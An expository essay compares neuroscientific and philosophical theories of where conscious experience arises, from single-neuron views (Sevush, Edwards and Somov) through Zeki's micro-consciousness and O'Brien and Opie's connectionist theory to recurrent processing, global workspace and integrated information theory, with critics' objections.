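Around 2000, two researchers independently concluded that each experience does occur in a single neuron. One was Steven Sevush, who worked in psychiatry and neurology, and the other was Jonathan Edwards, whose background is in immunology. Edwards later restated the case with the psychologist Pavel Somov. Both versions rely on the anatomy of neurons. A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, which are branches covered with synapses, the contacts where other neurons' fibres end. According to Edwards and Somov (2023), in *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*, each neuron receives signals from about 10,000 others and sends its own to about as many. Their argument has four steps:

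1. An experience combines many elements at once. The woman sees the shape of her friend's face, its colour and its smile together.
2. Elements combine only where the signals that carry them meet and act jointly on something.
3. In a brain, signals meet in this way only in the dendrites of single neurons.
4. So each experience belongs to a single neuron. Since each neuron's fibre branches to thousands of others, many neurons receive much the same signals, and the brain holds many copies of the experience.

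Edwards and Somov think that a brain probably contains thousands or millions of copies of an experience at once. They distinguish two kinds of unity that people often confuse. They accept that many elements come together in one experience, but they say it is merely an intuition that a brain has only one experience at a time.

Edwards does not deny that brains use distributed codes. He distinguishes representation as origin, a pattern of firing across many cells, from representation as input, the pattern of signals that arrives at one cell. In his illustration, 73,456 out of a million cells in the visual cortex fire when someone looks at a scene, but only 6,228 of them might send branches to a given cell in the temporal lobe, and 18,992 to a given cell in the prefrontal cortex. No cell receives the whole pattern, so on this view nothing experiences it. Edwards compares the brain to a city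 full of newspapers. The news is widely distributed, but each reader needs a copy with all the words, and a group of people who each received one word would learn nothing.

By the same reasoning, Edwards rejects cardinal cells as the place where anyone experiences a grandmother. Each of the thousand cells deals with one feature. The features come together only in later cells that receive signals from all thousand, and those later cells would experience the grandmother whether or not they fired. If a hundred cells each recognise a different mammal, Edwards expects all of them to receive the signals for a dog's legs and fur, although only one may fire.

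Concept cells give this theory little support, because their selectivity concerns when they fire, which is their output, and Edwards locates experience in the input. Sevush also distinguishes conscious cells from grandmother cells, which always stand for the same thing. A conscious cell would have a new experience whenever its inputs changed.

### Many cells and one person

Sevush assumes that every neuron has some experience, but that in most neurons it is simple and does not directly affect behaviour. Full human experience would occur in layer 5 pyramidal cells of the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe. This region receives signals about all five senses, emotion and memory. In most people, the left side of the region is also next to Broca's area, which is important for producing speech, so Sevush assigns the experiences that people can put into words to the left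 side.

If many cells each have the woman's experience, something must explain why she behaves like one person. In an earlier version of his paper, Sevush proposes that the cells receive similar signals and so send out similar ones, which add up, just as a crowd's gasp at a firework can be heard from a distance when one spectator's cannot. Adding the outputs would also remove errors. In 1999, thousands of people played chess over the internet against the champion Garry Kasparov, voting on each move, and together they seemed like a single strong opponent. Sevush suggests that a cell would not notice being outvoted. Because a neuron does not send signals back to its own dendrites, it would learn only the group's decision and would take that for its own intention.

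This arrangement loses much of the information. A neuron's output fibre carries at most several hundred bits per second, far less than its dendrites receive, and thousands of cells that all send the same message convey no more than one. In the earlier version, Sevush answered that details could come out one after another, as even a Shakespeare play can be written as a string of ones and zeros. In the published version, he proposes instead that the cells share a conscious pattern in one part of their dendrites but differ in their other inputs, so some fire and others stay silent, and the set of cells that fire expresses the content. If 50 out of 100 cells fire, there are about 10<sup>29</sup> possible sets. (Sevush gives 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is too low.) Edwards and Somov make a similar point with 160,000 marines who each raise or lower a white banner when someone asks who the president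 is, together producing a portrait that no marine could produce alone.

The number of possible sets shows that a group of cells has room for the content of an experience, but not that the cells which fire would reliably express that content. Also, if this proposal is right, what the woman says about her friend comes from a pattern across many cells. Someone who believes experiences occur in networks could say that her experience occurs in that pattern, and her behaviour would be the same either way.

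### Can one cell receive a whole scene?

Edwards and Somov use Barlow's estimate that an experience draws on about 1,000 signals. Barlow based it on the number of sensory inputs available and on how much people can retrieve from short-term memory. A pyramidal cell can have as many as 50,000 inputs, which seems more than enough. Sevush calculates that if only 40 of a cell's 40,000 synapses took part in an experience, each either active or not, they could form about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) patterns.

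That number makes a cell's capacity sound larger than it is. A row of 40 light switches also has a trillion possible settings, but at any moment it conveys only 40 yes-or-no facts. If each of the 50,000 inputs worked like a dot in a picture, together they would make a black-and-white image of about 224 by 224 dots, leaving none for colour, sound or memory. Edwards and Somov would reply that signals combine more like words than like dots, so a single input could mean "smiling". Whether 50,000 such inputs are enough then depends on how much detail an experience contains, not counting what the woman could find out by looking again.

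Several reviews of Edwards and Somov's paper, published on the same platform, Qeios, concern this question. Trewavas (2023) objects that a thousand signals cannot be enough when a large English dictionary has half a million words, but nobody is conscious of all those words at once. Irwin (2023) argues that every distinct landscape would need its own neuron, which would take more than the brain's 86 billion. This would be a problem for grandmother cells, but a cell that has different experiences when different synapses are active can serve for any number of landscapes.

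A better objection, from Irwin, is that Edwards and Somov never say how much of a scene one cell experiences. It might be a whole landscape or only the tree in the foreground. They accept that cells differ and that rather few would have the full experience of being a person. But their argument requires at least some cells to receive everything a person experiences together, and nobody has found such a cell. Sevush cites recordings of prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations of sight and sound, of sight, sound and touch, or of an object and its location, but these combinations are much narrower than a human experience. His version also requires the spatial pattern of firing in one layer of cortex to reappear across the dendrites of each conscious cell, and he had no direct evidence that it does.

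Sevush thinks cells with the full range of inputs would be hard for network theories to explain. This seems doubtful, because mixed selectivity is useful to a brain whether or not the neurons with it are conscious. Failing to find such cells would be more informative, and Sevush accepts that it would count against his theory.

One reviewer imagines the logician Kurt Gödel suddenly seeing how a proof should go, and doubts that one neuron could grasp the proof. A defender could answer that other cells do the reasoning and the conscious cell receives the result. Edwards and Somov similarly say that a conscious cell would sense motion because other cells signal it, not because it compares positions itself. The same answer would apply to Trewavas, who asks why humans evolved large brains if a single dendritic tree is enough for consciousness. But if one input can mean "the proof works", the cell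 can receive that message without receiving any of the steps, and it might feel that it understands the proof when it doesn't.

### Must the elements meet in one place?

The second step of the argument is the most important, and part of it is hard to deny. If the woman waves only when a face is both her friend's and smiling, then the signals about identity and expression must jointly affect something in her brain. Edwards and Somov give the example of a brain that responds to a red square and a blue triangle together, but not to a blue square and a red triangle. Such a brain must have some cells that receive signals about both colour and shape.

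However, this shows only where signals combine to produce a response. To reach a conclusion about experience, Edwards and Somov add that any other kind of combining would have no effect, so it could not have evolved and nobody could report it. They use this argument against the idea that the brain's electromagnetic field unifies experience. They say that when two people embrace, the electrical potentials in the two halves of one brain are no more unified than those in neighbouring halves of the two brains. Likewise, it matters that neurons fire at the same moment only because their signals then reach some other neuron together.

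A group of neurons can still have a joint effect through a chain of other neurons, without all of their signals arriving at one cell. Edwards and Somov reply that a chain is a sequence of separate events, which cannot also be a single event. This reply works only if an experience is a single indivisible event. If seeing a friend wave takes a few tenths of a second, neurons have time to exchange many signals, and the experience might consist of the whole exchange.

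The deeper disagreement is about whether an experience needs a receiver. Edwards holds that something must receive the signals that make up a percept. The comparison with newspapers is persuasive because news is no use without a reader. But if the woman's experience consists in the activity of many cells, nothing has to read that activity, just as Marr thought that nothing looks at what the cells are doing. The comparison therefore assumes what Edwards needs to prove, that an experience must have a receiver. In a 2023 review, Folgerø and Johansson raise the related doubt that integrating information may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Another reviewer suggests that ensembles of neurons do the integrating.

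Edwards also argues that the absence of a signal at a synapse gives a cell information, just as the white spaces on a printed page help convey its words. An experience therefore cannot belong only to the active pathways. It needs a boundary that includes silent inputs, and a dendritic tree has one. This is a good objection to theories that identify an experience with the signals currently being sent. But a cortical area also has boundaries and contains silent neurons, so the argument does not favor single cells over cortical areas.

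### Does the problem return inside the cell?

James saw a difficulty with the idea that individual cells are conscious. He noted that a cell is made of molecules, just as a brain is made of cells, so it is no more a single thing than the brain is. Bernroider makes the same objection in a 2023 review, arguing that Edwards and Somov have moved the problem of binding down to the neuron without solving it. Another reviewer asks why experience should occur in neurons rather than in synapses, for example.

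The anatomy makes this objection stronger. In a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a shaft more than a millimetre long separates the upper dendrites from the lower ones. Sevush describes how different parts of the tree process their inputs separately before they affect one another. Edwards and Somov accept that some signals may combine branch by branch, but they reject networks because events in a network happen one after another in different places. By that standard, much of the activity in a dendritic tree is also a series of separate events.

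They reply that the subject of experience is an indivisible mode of vibration that extends through the dendrites, something like a sound wave, rather than the cell as a collection of molecules. It might exist in the cytoskeleton, the scaffolding of fine tubes and threads inside a cell. Electrical potentials throughout the dendritic tree would affect the vibration simultaneously, and the vibration would influence whether the cell fires. They stress that this wave would be the hearer, not something heard. Sevush speculates instead about quantum entanglement within part of one dendritic tree. In entanglement, physically separate things share a single state.

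Edwards and Somov acknowledge that the existence of suitable vibrations is speculative, but cite a 2017 study by Craddock and colleagues as support. In a 2023 review, Aranda-Anzaldo points out that this study was mainly about how anaesthetics work, and that Craddock and colleagues described theories linking these tubes directly to consciousness as controversial and lacking experimental support. Irwin adds that there is no credible evidence that the tubes directly affect a neuron's electrical activity. Irwin also asks what makes some neurons' tubes conscious when all neurons have them, but this is less of a problem because Sevush already attributes some experience to every neuron.

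The argument therefore depends on the vibration, but nobody has observed it doing what the theory requires. Edwards and Somov dismiss larger units partly because no known structure could receive signals from across the brain as a single thing, but so far the same objection applies to the neuron.

Some critics object more broadly that a conscious part of the brain would be a homunculus, a little person in the head whose own experience would need explaining. Edwards replies that if explaining the experience of a part leads to an infinite regress, so does explaining the experience of the whole brain. This is fair, but it shows only that a cell is no worse a candidate for conscious experience than a whole brain.

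### Why losing a cell does not remove an experience

Neurons die throughout life, and people do not lose an experience each time one dies. If the woman's experience of her friend occurred in one particular cell, the death of that cell should end it. Sevush and Edwards answer that many other cells have the same experience. Sevush therefore predicts that a person would stop having reportable experiences only after losing nearly all of the left lateral prefrontal cortex. In 2005 he knew of no case in which damage had destroyed that whole region and nothing else.

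Trewavas objects that damage to specialised regions changes experience in specific ways, which should not happen if a single dendritic tree supports consciousness. But a region that analyses colour might send signals to all the conscious cells, in which case losing it would remove colour from each cell's experience. Experiments in which rats detect the stimulation of a single neuron do not settle the question either, because one reviewer notes that stimulating one neuron activates a broad network.

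The reviewer who brought up Gödel also asks whether a pain in a million neurons would feel different from a pain in one. Edwards holds that it would not, because a cell's inputs carry no information about whether other cells have experiences, so each would seem to itself to be the only one. Nobody could therefore discover the number of copies by introspection. Edwards recognises that, since experience survives damage to large areas of cortex, there must be either many local copies or one very extended experience. He chooses the copies because he assumes that whatever experiences a pattern must receive all of it.

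## The case that each content is conscious where it is coded

Two theories drop Edwards's assumption that something must receive the whole pattern of activity behind an experience. If activity in one area of the woman's brain is her experience of the colour of her friend's face, that activity does not have to reach anything else for her to see the colour. Activity in another area would be her experience of the face's movement, and there would be no final place where colour and movement come together before she sees them.

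The neuroscientist Semir Zeki developed one of these theories with Andreas Bartels, mainly to explain vision. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie based the other on distributed representation and meant it to cover every kind of experience.

### Colour, motion and form

V1 sends signals in parallel to several other visual areas, including V4, which specialises in colour, and V5, which specialises in motion. Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, suggests two reasons for this division of work. Any colour can occur with any shape or movement, so the brain can't infer one from another. Colour and motion also require different calculations. To work out the colour of a surface, the brain has to compare the light from it with the light from its surroundings at the same moment, whereas detecting motion requires comparing at least two successive moments.

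Many neuroscientists accept this specialisation without concluding anything about consciousness, but Zeki holds that activity at each stage of a visual pathway can become conscious without further processing elsewhere. He and Bartels called the resulting experiences "micro-consciousnesses".

Zeki argues that a stage which only prepared signals for the next would be wasteful, because perception would lose whatever that stage had worked out. This argument is weak, because nobody experiences the retina's preparation of signals, yet later areas use the results. His examples are better. People can see a complicated shape and also the separate lines in it. A red jumper looks the same red indoors and outdoors, yet people can also notice that the light has changed. Zeki attributes seeing the constant colour to V4 and noticing the change in light mainly to V1 and V2, so several stages of one pathway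 would each contribute to experience. But someone who believes in a final area where information comes together could reply that all this information is sent there.

Zeki does not think everything in a specialised area is conscious. Movement at the edge of the visual field can change activity in V5 even when people cannot see it, so he suggests that only some groups of cells there may be directly related to what people see.

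### Which colour went with which direction?

The best-known evidence for the theory concerns timing. In experiments that Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki first reported in 1997, one half of a screen alternated rapidly between two colours, such as red and green. In the other half, a checkerboard moved alternately up and down. Both halves alternated at the same rate, but the experimenters varied the delay between them. People had to say which colour went with which direction. In another version, a single checkerboard both moved and changed colour.

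Suppose each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, and the screen turns red halfway through the upward movement. Red then coincides with upward movement for 125 milliseconds and with downward movement for another 125, so neither answer is correct. But if people become aware of motion 80 milliseconds later than colour, the red they see overlaps with upward movement for 205 milliseconds and with downward movement for only 45. They should usually answer that red went with up. The experimenters can calculate the delay by comparing the answers for many offsets.

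Zeki reports that people perceive colour about 80 milliseconds before motion and about 40 milliseconds before the orientation of lines. In effect, they pair each colour with the direction of motion that was on the screen 80 milliseconds earlier. At one point in his paper he reverses this, pairing each direction with the colour from 80 milliseconds earlier, but that would happen only if people saw motion first. When people had to pair up-and-down movement in one half of the screen with left-and-right movement in the other, there was no delay, so comparing the two halves does not by itself produce one. The published averages come from only four people.

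People don't notice such mismatches in daily life because they appear only over periods of about a tenth of a second. Zeki infers that the visual brain has no central clock and that no part of it holds back what a person sees until colour, form and motion are all ready.

### Is the delay in experience or in judgement?

The experiments record which colour and direction people pair, not when they experience either. Direction takes at least two moments to establish, so a reversal of direction may be harder to place in time than a change of colour. A person might see both without delay and still match the reversal to a slightly later moment.

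Results from a simpler task give this objection some support. When people only have to say which of two changes came first, some researchers find that colour changes seem to precede simultaneous motion changes, but others find no difference. If the experience of motion always came 80 milliseconds late, the delay should appear in both tasks.

Zeki replies that if the delay depends on the task, then different tasks involving colour and motion take different times, so the brain mechanisms behind them are still asynchronous. That may be true, but he thereby concedes that the time a task takes may differ from when an experience occurs.

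His better reply is that the delay varies as we would expect from the physiology of vision. Arnold and Clifford made it longer or shorter by changing the angle between the two directions of motion. Movement in one direction suppresses or delays the response of V5 cells to later movement in the opposite direction, but has much less effect on their response to movement at a smaller angle. So when people paired an alternation between up and down with one between up and right, they saw the alternation between up and right earlier. V5 also responds weakly to moving dots that differ from their background in colour but not in brightness, and people saw these dots move later than ordinary dots.

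These results make it likely that the delay starts in visual processing. They do not show that experience starts when this processing ends, because whatever judges the timing would depend on the same signals and receive the slower ones late. Zeki himself notes that nobody has measured the time from the appearance of a stimulus to awareness of it. The experiments measure only the difference between two such times.

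Even if people experience colour 80 milliseconds before motion, it does not follow that they experience colour in V4 and motion in V5. The signals might travel to one common place, arrive at different times and become conscious on arrival. The experiments count against a common place only if no signal becomes conscious there until all have arrived.

### Three ways to hold information

*A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) distinguishes the brain states that carry information, called vehicles, from what the brain does with them. A vehicle theory identifies experience with the vehicles. In a process theory, a content becomes conscious because of what happens to its vehicle, for example when the brain broadcasts it widely.

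The obvious problem for a vehicle theory is that brains hold far more information than anyone experiences at one time. The woman knows when her friend's birthday is even while thinking about the traffic. O'Brien and Opie therefore identify experience only with information that the brain represents explicitly. Here they adapt a classification by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose own theory of consciousness they reject.

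Information is explicit if it currently has a physical object of its own. In a distributed network, this object is a stable pattern of activity, such as the one for the friend's face while the woman is looking at it. Information is potentially explicit if the network is not producing the pattern now but would produce it given the right input, perhaps the sound of the friend's name. Tacit information is built into how the network operates, through the strengths of its connections and the way its units respond to signals.

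O'Brien and Opie call a pattern stable when the neurons in a network fire simultaneously at constant rates. They think that before a network settles, its activity changes too quickly to form a single pattern that could represent something. They add that other networks need steady input before they too can settle. They also say that firing in dreamless sleep never forms stable patterns, which would explain why such sleep contains no experience even though neurons continue to fire.

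### Why distributed codes make the theory possible

When O'Brien and Opie wrote, the older account of thinking was that the brain manipulates symbols, much as a digital computer does. Suppose a computer has stored the sentences "She lives in Leeds" and "Leeds is in England". The conclusion that she lives in England is potentially explicit, because the computer could derive it. But the conclusion cannot affect anything else the computer does until the computer derives and stores it.

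People use much of their knowledge without being conscious of it. If the brain worked like a symbol-processing computer, it would have to encode that knowledge as symbols before using it, so it would contain a vast number of explicit representations that nobody experiences. Tacit operations could not replace all of these representations, because much of the knowledge is learned and consists of beliefs that have to interact. Anyone who thinks the brain processes symbols therefore has to say that only some explicit symbols are conscious.

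In commentaries published with O'Brien and Opie's article, Thomas and Atkinson, and also Van Gulick, object that conscious symbols might be of a different type from unconscious ones. O'Brien and Opie reply that computer scientists and psychologists distinguish types of symbol by what a system does with them. For example, the same marks can be an instruction or data, depending on how the machine uses them. A theory based on such types would be a process theory.

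In a distributed network, stored knowledge can have effects without first becoming a pattern of activity. The network that learned that chimpanzees like onions generalized this to gorillas without ever containing an active pattern for the statement that the two animals are alike. Its connections both stored the knowledge and did the calculating, so potentially explicit and tacit information had the same physical basis. O'Brien and Opie conclude that connections can carry out unconscious processing, and that the stable patterns can therefore be the conscious experiences.

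This shows only that a vehicle theory is possible. Mangan, another commentator, points out that networks usually provide the most information once they have settled. If settling always produced an experience, unconscious networks in the brain would have to do without this advantage, and Mangan sees no evidence that they do. O'Rourke gives the example of someone who cannot think of a woman's name, gives up and remembers it five minutes later. O'Brien and Opie have to say that the search in between involved no explicit representation, which O'Rourke finds barely believable.

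### An experience with many parts

O'Brien and Opie regard the brain as a large collection of specialised networks, hundreds or perhaps thousands of which may be in stable patterns at once. They take each of these patterns to be an experience, so on their view what the woman experiences at any moment is the sum of many separate experiences in different parts of her brain. They compare this to a recording in which each instrument has its own track.

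O'Brien and Opie think that ordinary experience fits this view. Someone reading sees the words, hears noises in the room and feels the pressure of the chair all at once, and closing their eyes removes only the sight of the words. Vision itself also has separable parts. In the well-known drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, the lines look the same while the object seen changes. They also cite patients who lost only their vision of motion after brain damage, and think the simplest explanation is that such experiences normally arise in the areas that were damaged.

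On this view, the patterns also explain why some experiences resemble each other. The possible patterns in a network form a space with one dimension for each neuron. Similar colours correspond to nearby points in one such space, and red and green to points that are far apart. Colours differ from sounds because the two belong to different networks, whose spaces differ in shape and number of dimensions. More abstract experiences, such as understanding a sentence, would occur in networks further from the senses. For example, a French speaker and an English speaker who hear the same French broadcast have similar experiences of sound, but only the French speaker experiences understanding.

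Coltheart does not recognise this description in his own experience. He imagines watching a train through binoculars and then noticing an aircraft above it. O'Brien and Opie would say that the observer is conscious of both and attends to one, but Coltheart reports only ever being conscious of one thing at a time. Introspection is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because anyone who checks whether they still feel the chair pressing against them is then attending to it.

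### Stable patterns without experience

Many commentators doubted that a stable pattern is enough for an experience. Cleeremans and Jiménez mention stable patterns across the retina's light receptors, which nobody seems to be aware of. Gilman asks whether a stable network of 28 cells in a laboratory dish would be conscious, and if so, of what.

O'Brien and Opie can accept some of these cases, because they allow that an experience may have no effect on other networks. A stable pattern in the retina could then be an experience that the woman cannot report. But this makes the theory hard to test, because a missing report would never count against it. McDermott adds that we might then be unable to introspect most of our conscious experiences.

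Experiments on unconscious meaning are harder to reconcile with this view. Velmans describes one by Groeger in which people completed the sentence "She looked ____ in her new coat" with either "smug" or "cosy". They heard the sentence in one ear and the word "snug" in the other. When "snug" was just loud enough to detect, they tended to choose "smug", which sounds like it. When it was too quiet to detect, they tended to choose "cosy", which is closer in meaning.

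O'Brien and Opie had argued in their article that experiments of this kind are flawed. People may briefly attend to the other ear and then forget what they heard. When experimenters flash a word just too briefly for people to see it, a few people may still glimpse it by chance, which could explain the small effects. But brief awareness does not explain why Groeger's quieter word had a different effect from the louder one. Perner and Dienes raise a similar problem about flashed words. Marcel found that hidden words made related words easier to process by as much as visible words did, but occasional glimpses should have produced a smaller effect.

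Zorzi and Umiltà describe patients who, after damage to the right parietal lobe, ignore everything on their left. Pictures on the ignored side still speed up the patients' responses to related objects on the right. In most network models, this happens because the first picture leaves a pattern of activity that overlaps with the pattern for the second. Connection strengths alone would not produce the effect. Zorzi and Umiltà suggest that the first pattern may never become stable. If so, O'Brien and Opie could still identify experience with stable patterns, but would have to give up the claim that activity represents nothing definite until it settles.

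Several commentators think that something further must happen to a stable pattern, such as access by another system, before a person experiences its content. O'Brien and Opie reply that experience would then make no difference to what people do. If a pain consisted in the effects of a pattern on the rest of the brain, it could not also cause those effects. This is a good argument against identifying pain with all of the pattern's effects, but not against identifying it with an early one, such as broadcasting, which could still cause the person to cry out.

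### Experience without stable patterns

Other commentators doubt that stability is necessary. William James compared the stream of consciousness to a bird that alternates between flying and perching. Lloyd, who is sympathetic to vehicle theories, complains that O'Brien and Opie keep only the perchings, the stable states, and asks why a slowly changing brain state should not be conscious. Reeke says that experience is never stable.

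O'Brien and Opie had anticipated part of this. Real networks can settle many times a second, they say, so a rapid series of stable patterns could produce an experience that seems continuous. They also reject the idea that the brain must have a property in order to represent it. Neurons can represent green grass without being green, and by the same reasoning a steady pattern in V5 could represent movement. Seeing things change therefore does not show that the underlying patterns are unstable.

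More seriously, O'Brien and Opie never say how long a pattern must last to count as stable. Suppose a network settles ten times a second. Each pattern then lasts at most 100 milliseconds, during which a neuron firing at 20 spikes a second produces about two spikes. Two spikes are hardly enough to tell whether a neuron is firing at a constant rate. Averaging over a longer period would solve this problem but combine several patterns into one.

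Dennett and Westbury argue that stability also depends on what receives the activity. A network might run repeatedly through a complicated cycle. Its activity would seem unstable from moment to moment, but another network that sampled it at the right times would receive perfectly regular input. If so, stability is not purely a property of the network itself, although a vehicle theory requires it to be.

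Vinter and Perruchet object that people would have no experience while learning, because a network becomes stable only when training ends. They seem to confuse the stability of a network's connections with the stability of its activity. Learning changes the connections over a long period, but the activity can settle in response to each input during that time.

### Where does one network end?

If each stable pattern across a network is an experience, the number of experiences depends on where one network ends and the next begins. Pólya and Tarnay compare this problem to the ancient puzzle of how many grains make a heap. One neuron firing steadily is presumably not an experience and a million may be, but no single neuron seems to make the difference. Pólya and Tarnay expect O'Brien and Opie to leave neuroscientists to determine the number.

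Thomas and Atkinson ask why activity within one network forms a single experience when activity across two networks does not. A process theorist can answer that neurons belong together when they work on the same task, but O'Brien and Opie cannot give that answer without making experience depend on what the neurons do.

The boundary matters especially for their theory, because they explain the character of an experience by the space of patterns its network can enter. If another thousand neurons belong to the network, the space has a thousand more dimensions and perhaps a different shape, so the experience should be different too. Anatomy may help locate the boundary, since the brain has densely connected regions, but those regions are also connected to one another.

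### Areas and networks

Zeki agrees with O'Brien and Opie that experience has many locations and that a content does not have to travel to a common one. But Zeki assigns attributes such as colour and motion to anatomical areas, or to groups of cells within them, while O'Brien and Opie assign each content to a pattern across a whole network, wherever that network is.

This difference matters when the same neurons code several things. O'Brien and Opie say that a pattern represents only one content at a time, because it occupies a single point in its network's space. If one network codes both who the friend is and whether she is smiling, the content must be something like "my friend, smiling", and the smile has no location separate from the friend's identity. Zeki doubts that single cells in the visual areas code colour, form and motion together. He argues that such cells would have to wait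 for the slowest signal, and people would not see these attributes at different times, as they do. He also cites experiments in which people's mistakes about an object's colour were independent of their mistakes about its form.

The two theories also differ on timing. O'Brien and Opie suggest that people experience events as simultaneous when the corresponding patterns occur at the same time, and that evolution has wired the brain to produce such patterns together. Someone typing therefore sees and feels each keystroke at the same time. If Zeki is right, this wiring is imperfect even within vision, because people see motion 80 milliseconds after colour. He thinks the brain binds the two afterwards, outside the visual areas. O'Brien and Opie think no further binding is needed if the patterns for colour and motion represent the same place.

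## The case for interaction across a network

Zeki's theory and O'Brien and Opie's theory both imply that the woman could experience the colour of her friend's face even if the neurons that code the colour affected nothing else in her brain. Defenders of the network position think this is impossible. They hold that neurons can code a colour or a face without producing any experience, and that experience arises only when neurons in different places act on one another in the right way.

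Theories differ on what kind of interaction consciousness requires. Recurrent processing theory requires feedback between areas of the sensory cortex. The global neuronal workspace theory requires long-range neurons to spread information across the brain. Integrated information theory (IIT) requires a set of units to constrain one another as a whole.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People who hold the network position often say that experience emerges from the activity of many neurons, which can mean two different things. Philosophers call a property of a whole weakly emergent if the parts and their relations explain it. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and the way drivers brake and speed up explains why. A strongly emergent property would be one that even someone who knew everything about the parts and how they interact could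 not explain.

Recurrent processing theory and the workspace theory need only the weak kind. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), defenders of five theories each summarised their own commitments. Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, and Stanislas Dehaene, who helped to develop the workspace theory, both call their theories functionalist. On a functionalist theory, a state is conscious because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist therefore thinks that explaining how neurons perform this function also explains the experience. Dehaene accepts that a machine could in principle have the same architecture.

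IIT is harder to classify. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects. Someone who knew how every unit in a system responds to the others could in principle calculate this structure, so the structure is weakly emergent. In the paper, "irreducible" means that cutting a system into parts would change what it can do, not that the parts fail to explain it. But the paper postulates that the structure is an experience, and no calculation shows why the structure should feel like anything.

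IIT also implies that even a very simple system can have a minimal experience, so consciousness does not first appear when enough unconscious parts come together. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (*Integrated information theory*, 2026) accept that this is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists nearly everywhere. They don't regard it as a special weakness, since no prominent theory explains how wholly unconscious matter comes to have experiences.

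### Feedback in the sensory cortex

Lamme divides the brain's response to a picture into four stages:

1. For about the first 100 milliseconds, signals travel forwards from V1 to higher visual areas, and neurons along the way respond to their usual features.
2. By about 200 milliseconds, this forward sweep may have reached frontal areas that prepare actions.
3. Around the same time, higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, which change their activity and send new signals forwards.
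4. If the exchange spreads to the frontal cortex, the person can attend to the picture, hold it in memory and report it.

Lamme thinks the person experiences the picture from the third stage onwards. When the woman looks at her friend, a neuron in V1 first responds only to a short edge. Feedback then changes its firing according to the wider scene, such as whether the edge belongs to the face or to the wall behind it. In this way, feedback groups features into objects. Lamme regards this grouping as the main thing to explain about vision, because people see one scene even though 30 to 40 areas process different aspects of it.

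The forward sweep can reach higher visual areas without producing any experience. It occurs in anaesthetised animals and when experimenters "mask" a picture by showing another so soon afterwards that people do not see the first. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues found that invisible faces activated the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. People saw a face only when this region also interacted with lower visual areas.

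On Lamme's theory, a distributed code is therefore not enough for consciousness. The forward sweep already produces patterns across many neurons, from which an experimenter may be able to tell that a face is present. O'Brien and Opie could perhaps agree, since a network may need feedback to settle into a stable pattern. But they would say that the stable pattern is the experience, whereas Lamme emphasises the exchange between areas.

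Another of Fahrenfort's experiments separates feedback from attention. It used discs with missing wedges, arranged so that people see the outline of a shape that isn't there. The researchers could decode the contrast of the discs from activity in the visual cortex whether or not people noticed them. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory shape, but an attentional blink, in which people miss a second target because they are still dealing with the first, did not. Lamme concludes that feedback can group the parts of a figure without attention. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that people experienced the shape during the blink, when they could not report it.

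The main objection to recurrent processing theory concerns inattentional blindness. Suppose a woman is reading a message on her phone when her friend walks past in plain view, and she later says that she saw nobody. If her visual areas exchanged the right signals, Lamme has to say that she did see her friend, while Dehaene says that she did not. Melanie Boly, who presented IIT in the same debate, says that she may have experienced some simple features without experiencing a face. Stephen Fleming, who defends another theory, doubts that a theory that contradicts people's reports in this way still explains what it was meant to explain.

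Lamme replies that a successful theory may overrule common sense, as quantum physics did, and that people's experience is richer than their reports suggest. In one kind of experiment, people see an array of objects and then a second array in which one object has changed, and they usually miss the change. But if a cue points to the object's position after the first array disappears and before the second appears, they can often say what was there. So a detailed representation of the first array must have lasted until the second one overwrote it.

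People may not have experienced all the details before the cue. Dehaene cites experiments in which a cue made people conscious of a faint stimulus hundreds of milliseconds after the stimulus had appeared. On his interpretation, the details were stored unconsciously, and the cue brought some of them into consciousness. Both interpretations fit what people say in these experiments.

Dehaene also objects that each sense has its own feedback loops. If local loops are enough for consciousness, the sight of the friend's face and the sound of her voice might be two separate experiences. The theory would need something more to explain how people become aware of having made a mistake, which is not a sensory experience. Lamme's account of unity works best for the parts of a visual scene and doesn't obviously extend to either case.

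### Ignition in a global workspace

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that a content is conscious when many of the mind's specialised processes can use it. Dehaene and colleagues turned this into a theory about neurons. They proposed a workspace of neurons with long fibres, especially in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere. These neurons receive signals from specialised areas and send signals back to them.

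When the friend comes into view, the woman's visual cortex processes her friend's face unconsciously. If the signal is strong enough and she is attending to it, it activates some of the workspace neurons. These neurons then amplify activity in the visual areas that activated them. Beyond a certain threshold, activity rises suddenly across the whole network. Dehaene calls this "ignition" and compares it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Other systems can now use the information, so the woman can say her friend's name, remember the meeting or decide to wave.

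A simple loop shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a group of neurons is active whenever its total input exceeds 0.5, and while active it receives an extra input of 0.6 from other neurons that it has activated. A signal of 0.4 from the visual cortex leaves the group silent, but a signal of 0.55 activates it and its total input rises to 1.15, so a slightly stronger signal makes a large difference. If the friend now disappears behind a bus, the group still receives 0.6 from the loop and stays active until something suppresses it. In Dehaene's workspace, a conscious experience requires at least 100 to 200 milliseconds of such activity, but a content can stay active for much longer. Ignition can also begin without any stimulus, as when someone remembers a face with their eyes closed.

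Active workspace neurons inhibit the others, so the workspace can hold only one content at a time. Other information is delayed, or fades before it becomes conscious. However, one content can have many features. Dehaene allows that someone can be conscious of a person's face, voice and words at once, because different dimensions of the workspace's activity can represent different features. He says evidence of two incompatible conscious contents at the same moment would seriously challenge the theory.

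Dehaene holds that each conscious content corresponds to a distributed pattern of active and inhibited neurons across the workspace, and he stresses that this is not a localist theory. But he does not think that a distributed code is enough to make its content conscious. Information remains unconscious if the brain stores it only in the strengths of connections, if the neurons that carry it have no working link to the workspace, if their activity is too brief and weak to cause ignition, or if attention is elsewhere.

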